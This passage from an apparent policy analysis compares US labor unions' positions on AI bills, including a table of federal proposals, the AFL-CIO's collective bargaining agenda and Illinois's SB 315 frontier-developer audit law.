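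The union leaders' reasons were close to their members' interests. O'Brien liked that the bill put "working people at the table", and Local 104's Karla Schumann mentioned apprenticeships. Weingarten began with safety, calling it and innovation "two sides of the same coin", but the bill she endorsed pays for AI's effects on workers and does not restrict what developers build.

| Proposal | What it would do | Union positions |
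|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium (Sanders) | Halt construction until Congress passes AI rules | Nurses and university professors in favor, IBEW against, AFT declined to support it |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Tax technology companies to help workers | AFT, Teamsters and two Arizona locals in favor |
| FRONTIER Act | Create a regulator and evaluations, without binding safety standards | Unclear |
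| MONITOR Act | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms | Unclear |

The AFL-CIO's federal agenda has similar priorities to Kelly's list. On November 30, its Tech Institute and three partners published the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. They recommended bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions, and argued that unions had already won limits on surveillance and protection from job losses through bargaining. An earlier brief in the series dealt with unemployment insurance. Bargaining is a sensible way to address a hospital's use of software to score its nurses, but it can't do much about a dangerous model unless the union represents the people who build it.

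Illinois could show whether unions are more active on safety bills at the state level. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Before a hearing on a bill, organizations in Illinois can file witness slips, short forms saying whether they support or oppose it. These could be compared directly with California's support lists, but it's unclear whether any union filed one on SB 315.

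The audits in SB 315 and the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act are both close to the independent verification that Weingarten asked for in December. Endorsing the SAFE AI Act by name would commit the AFT to more than her column did, because the union's lobbyists would then have to ask members of Congress to back the bill, including some who also want the building trades' support.
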